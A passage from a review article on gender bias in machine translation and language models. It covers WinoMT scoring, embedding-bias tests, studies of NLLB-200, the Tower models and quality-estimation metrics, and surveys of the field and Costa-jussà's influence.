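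The language-specific design has limits too. In Spanish, its accuracy differed by 21 points between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that contradict it, compared with 7 for the shared system. It was more accurate overall but relied more on stereotypes. In Russian, it did not help. Some of the Russian errors reflect the language itself. According to Costa-jussà and colleagues, the Russian words for "physician" and "lawyer" have no feminine form, so no architecture could produce one.

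### Testing in more languages

By 2023 Costa-jussà was at Meta, where she worked on a much broader test. In *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues combined 118 descriptions of people with three sentence patterns, such as "I have friends who are … people", to make 325 English sentences. Professional linguists translated these into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where the language has them. Only 26 of the languages had enough gendered versions for a comparison of translation quality.

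Most of the English sentences leave gender open, so a masculine and a feminine translation are equally correct. The team translated them with NLLB-200, Meta's open system for 200 languages, and scored the same output against masculine and feminine human translations using spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works on pieces of words and suits many scripts. The output scored about 8 points higher against the masculine versions on average, with gaps of 26.4 in Arabic and 22.6 in Spanish. Accepting either version added only 0.7 points to the masculine score, which suggests that the system seldom wrote feminine forms.

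Grammar explains some of this gap, because one of the three patterns is about "friends", and Spanish and many related languages traditionally use the masculine plural for a mixed group. The team acknowledged this and suggested repeating the comparison without those sentences.

A gender gap is harder to excuse in translation into English, because English doesn't mark gender in these sentences and the masculine and feminine versions should have the same translation. Yet the feminine versions scored 3.8 points lower. NLLB-200 correctly translated *Tengo amigos huérfanos* as "I have friends who are orphans", but mistranslated *Tengo amigas huérfanas* as "I have friends who are widows."

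Stereotypes sometimes overrode the masculine default. "I have friends who have been widowed" and "I'm a homemaker" both became feminine in Spanish. When the team translated *amo de casa*, the Spanish for a male homemaker, into Catalan, the result was *el senyor de casa*, "the lord of the house".

By contrast, *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, including Costa-jussà, 2024) used a large dataset of about six million sentences in an initial eight languages. Linguists translated the patterns, nouns and descriptions separately, and a program combined them with the correct grammatical agreement. The masculine advantage was again large, at more than 12 points for translation from English and almost 4 when only the gender of the source differed. The points are on the chrF scale, which compares runs of characters, so they do not show whether the bias grew or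 shrank after 2023.

### Language models as translators

Large language models have since taken over much of this work. Most of them have only a decoder, which takes the instruction and the source sentence as one text and continues it with the translation. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (March 2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues examined whether this design makes the models better at using the gender information in a sentence.

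One study compared three related models on English–Italian translation. Llama 2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and suitable responses. The study also compared three encoder-decoder systems that Manna had tested in 2025.

Ordinary accuracy can flatter a system, because one that always makes librarians female is right whenever the librarian is a woman. Two further measures deal with this:

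- **Minimal pair accuracy** uses pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". A pair counts as correct only if the system gets both sentences right.
- **Prior bias** replaces the pronoun with "they" and records how often the system still chooses a masculine form for the occupation.

| System | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Minimal pairs | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
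| OPUS-MT (encoder-decoder) | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | not measured |
| NLLB-200 (encoder-decoder) | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | not measured |
| mBART (encoder-decoder) | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not measured |
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The language models had no general advantage. Even TowerInstruct, though much larger and newer than mBART, scored slightly lower on minimal pairs. Instruction tuning did triple the score on minimal pairs and more than double accuracy for women. But accuracy for men fell by 5.5 points, so part of the improvement was a shift of errors from women to men.

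Attention from the translated occupation to the feminine pronoun had already grown in TowerBase, but its output was no better than Llama 2's. The output improved only after instruction tuning. One reading is that extra translation data had helped the model find the pronoun, and instruction tuning trained it to use it in the translation. Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the tuning was responsible.

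All three language models date from 2023 or 2024 and have seven billion parameters, so these scores may not hold for the largest current ones. But ChatGPT, a newer system, still showed bias in September 2025, when it produced a female housekeeper for "he" and a male farmer for "she".

Language models offer one way around the forced choice. Researchers can state in the prompt whether they want masculine, feminine or neutral forms, an approach that Savoldi and colleagues describe in their 2025 review. This helps a user who knows the person's gender and thinks to mention it, but someone who cannot read the target language may never notice that the translation involved a choice of gender.

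### Masculine generics and missing female characters

Similar defaults appear when language models write their own text. In French, a writer may use a masculine noun, called a masculine generic, for a mixed group or a person of unknown gender. In *Man Made Language Models?* (October 2026), Doyen and Todirascu used a database of more than 16,000 nouns for people to look for masculine generics in six models' answers to general requests in French. About 78.55% of the answers contained masculine generics when the request did, compared with about 27.57% when it did not.

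Much of the behaviour is therefore imitation of the user, but more than a quarter of the answers introduced masculine generics unprompted. The models rarely used gender-fair wording unless the user did so first. French grammar treats the masculine generic as neutral, so whether it is biased depends on how readers interpret it. Doyen and Todirascu count it as bias because psychological studies of language have found that it makes readers think of men.

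The models' behaviour is stranger in English, which has no such rule. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), researchers gave six models the opening of a children's story: "And then the [animal] said, 'I must go to the [setting].' Upon arriving…" Using seven animals and four settings, they collected 23,800 stories. The animal was "it" or had no pronoun in 57.2% of the stories, was male in 41% (9,673 stories) and was female in 2.2% (513). Of the animals that had a gender, 95% were male.

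The models differed widely in how often they made animals male. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), the University of Washington's August announcement of the study, GPT-5.1 made 65% of the animals male and Gemini 2.5 made 63%. People who completed similar stories made the animal male in 39.8% of cases. Olmo 3 had the smallest male share, at 12%, and made 85% of the animals neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most female characters, at 4%. Cats, the animal the models most often made female, were female in only 7% of stories.

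Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies steer their models towards neutral wording to avoid gender bias where the gender is unclear. The researchers could test the models only from the outside, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the steering reduced the number of male characters in some models' stories but did almost nothing to increase the number of female ones. Olmo 3 would seem a clear improvement on human writers if judged only by its use of masculine pronouns, but just 3.2% of its stories had a female main character.

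## How bias is measured, and what later reviews found

### Scoring a translation with WinoMT

Most accuracy figures for occupations come from WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). They combined two English test sets for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. One of the sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." A label marks the doctor as the person to check, and "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. Scoring takes three steps:

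1. The system translates the sentence. In the example, the Spanish output has *el doctor* and *la enfermera*.
2. An alignment program matches the English words to their translations, here "the doctor" to *el doctor*.
3. A grammar program identifies the gender of the matched words. *El doctor* is masculine and the label is feminine, so the translation counts as wrong.

*La doctora* would have been correct. The test does not score the nurse's gender, which the sentence leaves open, so the stereotype in *la enfermera* does not affect the result.

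Besides overall accuracy, Stanovsky and colleagues calculate a gender gap between sentences about men and women, and a stereotype gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that contradict it. Both gaps use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, recall is the share of sentences about women that are translated as feminine, and precision is the share of feminine translations that are about women. Ignoring the few neutral sentences, a system that always used the masculine would have 100% recall and 50% precision for men, which gives an F1 of 67. Its F1 for women would be 0, so the gender gap would be 67 points.

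A system can score well on one gap and poorly on the other. In 2019 Microsoft Translator had a gender gap of 0.0 in German but a stereotype gap of 30.2, the largest of the four commercial systems in that language. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) adds that a large negative gap is as undesirable as a large positive one. It also notes that WinoMT cannot measure translation quality because it has no human translations for comparison, so a system that correctly writes *la doctora* could get full marks even if the rest of the sentence is garbled.

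The automatic scoring is fairly reliable. Native speakers checked samples from every system and language, and agreed with the scoring 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable, since the masculine and feminine forms of "baker" look the same in written Hebrew, and the Spanish word *sastre* (tailor) has no feminine form. The sentences are also artificial, and some are ambiguous. For example, "her" could refer to a third person.

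A system can score higher without making better use of the pronoun. When Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's, Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. The stereotypes attached to the adjectives had counteracted those attached to the occupations. This method is useless in practice because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

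### Do embedding tests predict what systems do?

WinoMT is an extrinsic measure because it tests how a system behaves on a task. The embedding test of Caliskan and colleagues is intrinsic because it tests the embeddings themselves. Work on debiasing embeddings assumed that a better intrinsic score would lead to a fairer system. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

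They trained English and Spanish embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and deliberately made them more or less biased. For some models, they removed sentences from the training text, either stereotypical ones like "She was a talented housekeeper" or their opposites. For others, they adjusted the finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" closer to "housekeeper" or further from it. After each change, they ran the embedding test and measured the gender gap in a system that used the embeddings for either coreference or hate speech detection. If the assumption were right, the two results would rise and fall together across the hundreds of models.

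Bias measured in embeddings correlated positively with bias in applications in only a few conditions. In coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the embedding test correlated positively with the gap in how much abuse the system caught when the researchers had adjusted finished embeddings, but negatively when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation.

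The Spanish experiments also revealed a problem with the existing translation of the embedding test. Its nouns for science and art, such as *ciencia* and *novela*, were almost all grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, so the test partly measured grammatical gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

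They did not test translation or contextual embeddings, where the relationship could differ. Still, a lower score on an embedding test is weak evidence that a system built on the embeddings will treat people more fairly.

### What feminine translations cost

Even extrinsic scores give little information about how much trouble a wrong gender causes someone. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this directly. They gave 88 people English sentences with Google Translate's translations to correct. Different people edited the same translation to refer to a woman and to a man, so a consistent difference in effort had to come from gender. Most participants were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students.

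The table gives the total time in hours and minutes for 250 sentences, and the number of sentences that needed any editing.

| Translation into | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edited, feminine | Edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the source | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speakers on themselves, gender not stated | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender not stated | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
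| Spanish, biographies, gender not stated | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, biographies, gender not stated | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, same biographies, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The gap was smallest where the English sentence stated the gender, though even there the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students had the largest gap in edits, probably because they corrected little besides gender.

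Savoldi and colleagues also calculated what the extra editing would cost a customer. Under one common pricing scheme, the rate goes up when a translation needs more than 10 edits per 100 words. The feminine Italian versions averaged 10.92 and the masculine ones 4.60, so 5,629 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. This 14% difference depends on the feminine average being just over the threshold. With a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both versions and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

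BLEU, the usual automatic measure, reflected little of the gap in human effort. For each sentence, the team compared the difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine reference translations with the difference in human effort. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time, where a close match would be near −1.

The study tested only one translation system and used only sentences that required a gendered form. The gap would be smaller in ordinary text, which contains fewer references to people. But biographies and CVs, which people often need translated, contain many such references.

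### When the scoring program is biased

Unlike BLEU, newer programs called quality estimation metrics score a translation using only the source text and the output. Developers use them to filter training data and choose among candidate translations, so bias in a metric can spread to the translation system.

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested eleven of these metrics on professional translations of English sentences that didn't specify gender. The translations came in pairs that differed only in gendered words. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher, though both were equally correct. Most also scored gender-neutral wording below gendered wording. The differences were often small, but even a small one is enough to decide between two otherwise identical translations.

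When a preceding sentence revealed the person's gender, only one gendered form was correct. CometKiwi 22, one of the metrics, failed to score the correct form higher in 28% of cases when it received that sentence only in English. Adding a translation of the sentence cut the error rate to 19%. Across the metrics, however, most of the improvement was in cases about men. CometKiwi 22 had made slightly fewer errors about women than about men, but with the translation it made 6.68 times as many about women.

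*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 33 language pairs, with 8,771 texts about occupations in each. All ten metrics gave significantly different scores to masculine and feminine versions. Masculine forms had the largest advantage for jobs such as plumber and ship's engineer. Feminine forms scored higher for fashion models, child care workers and midwives, but generally by smaller margins.

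These results are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size. Filandrianos and colleagues express each gap as a percentage of the metric's observed range, but for one metric they report an average gap of 104%, which is impossible because a gap cannot exceed the range. A language model also wrote the translations. A second model checked a sample and judged that 2% to 13% of the pairs, depending on the language, differed in more than gender, though many of those judgments turned out to be wrong.

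### What counts as bias

Bias measures can disagree because they measure different things under the same name. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on gender, racial and other biases in NLP. They found that 16% gave a vague reason for the work or none, and 32% showed no ethical concern, often treating bias as a matter of system performance. Thirty papers cited allocational harms such as unfair hiring, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

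Researchers often justified studying bias in embeddings by the harm it could cause in applications. Typically, they warned that biased embeddings could affect the screening of job applications, then measured only the embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results show why that is a problem. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers state explicitly which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also urged researchers to treat stereotyping as harmful in itself and to work with the communities that the systems affect.

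The Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, which Costa-jussà has co-organised since 2019, adopted the first of these recommendations. It asks authors for a bias statement, a passage describing the harmful behaviour and whom it harms. In the preface to *The 3rd Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), she and her co-organisers thank the reviewers for their comments on the technical content and the bias statements. The first paper in the volume, by Eva Vanmassenhove and Johanna Monti, cites Blodgett and colleagues in the heading of its bias statement. The practice continued in *The 5th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2024).

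The bias statements vary in how much they explain. Vanmassenhove and Monti describe how systems consistently translate ambiguous sentences into one gender without warning the user, but say little about whom this harms. In the 2024 volume, Yifan Wang and Vera Demberg connect stereotypes in language models to the careers that girls and boys later choose. Their method makes the models' word probabilities more equal, but its effect on anyone's career remains an assumption. Bias statements make such gaps between what a method changes and the harm it is meant to address easier to see.

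### Four later reviews

Four reviews from 2021 to 2025 examined the field more broadly, with different methods.

| Review | Material | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Savoldi and colleagues, 2021 | Translation research, with linguistics and social science | Studies lack a shared framework and focus narrowly on solving technical problems |
| Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021 | 304 papers on gender bias in NLP | Narrow definitions, mostly English, few shared baselines, new models released without bias tests |
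| Devinney and colleagues, 2022 | 176 papers on gender bias in NLP | Most papers treat gender as binary, and about half never define it |
| Savoldi and colleagues, 2025 | 133 papers on gender in translation | Research neglects people, context and most languages |

In their conceptual 2021 review, Savoldi and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of harm and three sources of bias: society's existing inequalities, technical decisions, and how people come to use a system. Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed a wider range of papers and found that definitions of bias often covered only one of the ways it appears.

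In *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) asked what researchers mean by gender. They read 126 papers collected in 2020, then a random sample of 50 from 2020 and 2021. The share that treated gender as binary fell from 94% in the first set to 82% in the second, but the share that did not clearly define gender barely changed, from 49% to 48%. The share that covered languages other than English more than doubled, to 42%.

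The reviews agree on much, partly because they cover many of the same papers. Devinney and colleagues, for example, took 115 of their first 126 papers from the list that Blodgett and colleagues had compiled.

### A decade of translation research

Savoldi and colleagues open their 2025 review with a story that the historian of science Londa Schiebinger published in 2014. She had invited Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop on masculine defaults in translation. They listened for about 20 minutes, then said, "We can fix that!" Savoldi and colleagues ask whether they did.

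The reviewers searched titles and abstracts in the main archive of NLP research in December 2024. They got 308 results and kept 133 papers that dealt mainly with translation and the gender of people. Two reviewers then recorded eleven features of each paper, including its languages, its idea of gender and any remedy it proposed.

| Feature | Papers |
|---|---|
| Works on single sentences | 118 of 133 |
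| Treats gender as binary | 105 of 133 |
| Proposes a remedy | 51 of 133 |
| Uses human evaluation | 40 of 133 |
| Considers gender together with other social characteristics | 5 of 133 |
| Discusses the social side of bias | 58 of the 108 explicitly about bias |

Of the 40 papers that used human evaluation, 27 had linguists check the output. Another 12 surveyed people whom the systems might affect, and all 12 dealt with language beyond masculine and feminine forms. Only one involved such people in the research itself. English–German was the most common language pair, with 58 papers, and no pair outside the top 25 appeared in more than two.

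Testing sentences in isolation also affects the results, because an earlier sentence may make a person's gender clear. Large language models can process far more text at once than older translation systems, so these tests can miss one of their main advantages.

None of the 51 remedies was clearly the best. Some retrained systems, while others rewrote finished translations or gave a language model special instructions. Researchers tested them on different benchmarks, often for a few languages, so the gains are hard to compare.

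### Is there a technical fix?

Savoldi and colleagues argue that no single technical fix will suffice, partly because nobody has agreed on what an unbiased system would do. They asked DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini to translate "The girl met with her partner" into Italian, German and French, and every translation made the partner a man. Most translations of "The boy met with his partner" did the same. That second result would improve the systems' scores on a test for the assumption that couples are heterosexual, but lower them on a test for masculine defaults.

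They also argue that there is no fixed goal, because languages acquire new neutral forms, ideas of gender change, and users legitimately want different things. In a survey they cite, people disagreed about how to translate new English pronouns such as "xe". Offering a choice of translations helps with simple sentences, but the number of versions grows quickly. A sentence about four people of unstated gender has 2⁴ = 16 combinations of masculine and feminine, before counting neutral forms.

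This argument is strong when the source leaves gender open, because a higher score can then only show that a system conforms better to somebody's idea of a fair choice. It is weaker when the source states the gender, because there is then a correct answer and engineering can bring systems closer to it. In one Italian sentence from the review, a man recalls wanting to be a "sexy dancer", with masculine forms throughout. DeepL and Google Translate made the dancer a woman in German, but ChatGPT and Gemini translated the gender correctly.

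Accuracy on clear cases has still improved only partially. Balanced training data barely helped where the pronoun contradicted the stereotype, and instruction tuning raised accuracy for women partly by lowering it for men.

The review's counts are not enough to determine how far such gains could go, because they only show what researchers have studied, and the reviewers did not combine the effects of the 51 remedies. If 118 papers dealt with single sentences, longer context is a largely untested remedy rather than a failed one. The case against a complete technical solution therefore rests mainly on the disagreement over what counts as fair.

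### The influence of the 2019 article

The documented influence of Costa-jussà's article is small. The 2025 review cites it twice, once among earlier efforts to survey the field and once, alongside Sun and colleagues, as one of the first surveys of gender bias in NLP. Neither citation uses a finding from the article. Earlier citations likewise use it for general background or to point out a gap in coverage.

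Later researchers make more specific use of her experiments. Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 review uses her comparison of shared and language-specific systems to show that design can affect bias. Their 2025 review lists her work on debiased embeddings among the remedies. Filandrianos and colleagues cite that work and the balanced-data experiment but not the article. These citations show that researchers know and use the experiments, but they aren't evidence that the article prompted the later work.

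The workshop has had a broader effect, although Costa-jussà shares the credit with her co-organisers. It first met in the summer of 2019, before the article appeared, so it cannot be a result of the article. Submissions rose from 19 in 2019 to 36 in 2024, and the 2025 review lists the workshop as one reason for the growth in research on gender in translation. The workshop has also brought in critics of the field's methods. Hila Gonen, who had shown that debiased embeddings keep much of their bias, became an organiser in 2021, and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant joined in 2024. That year the workshop ran a shared task, in which teams work on the same problem, with the multilingual test set that Costa-jussà's group at Meta had built.
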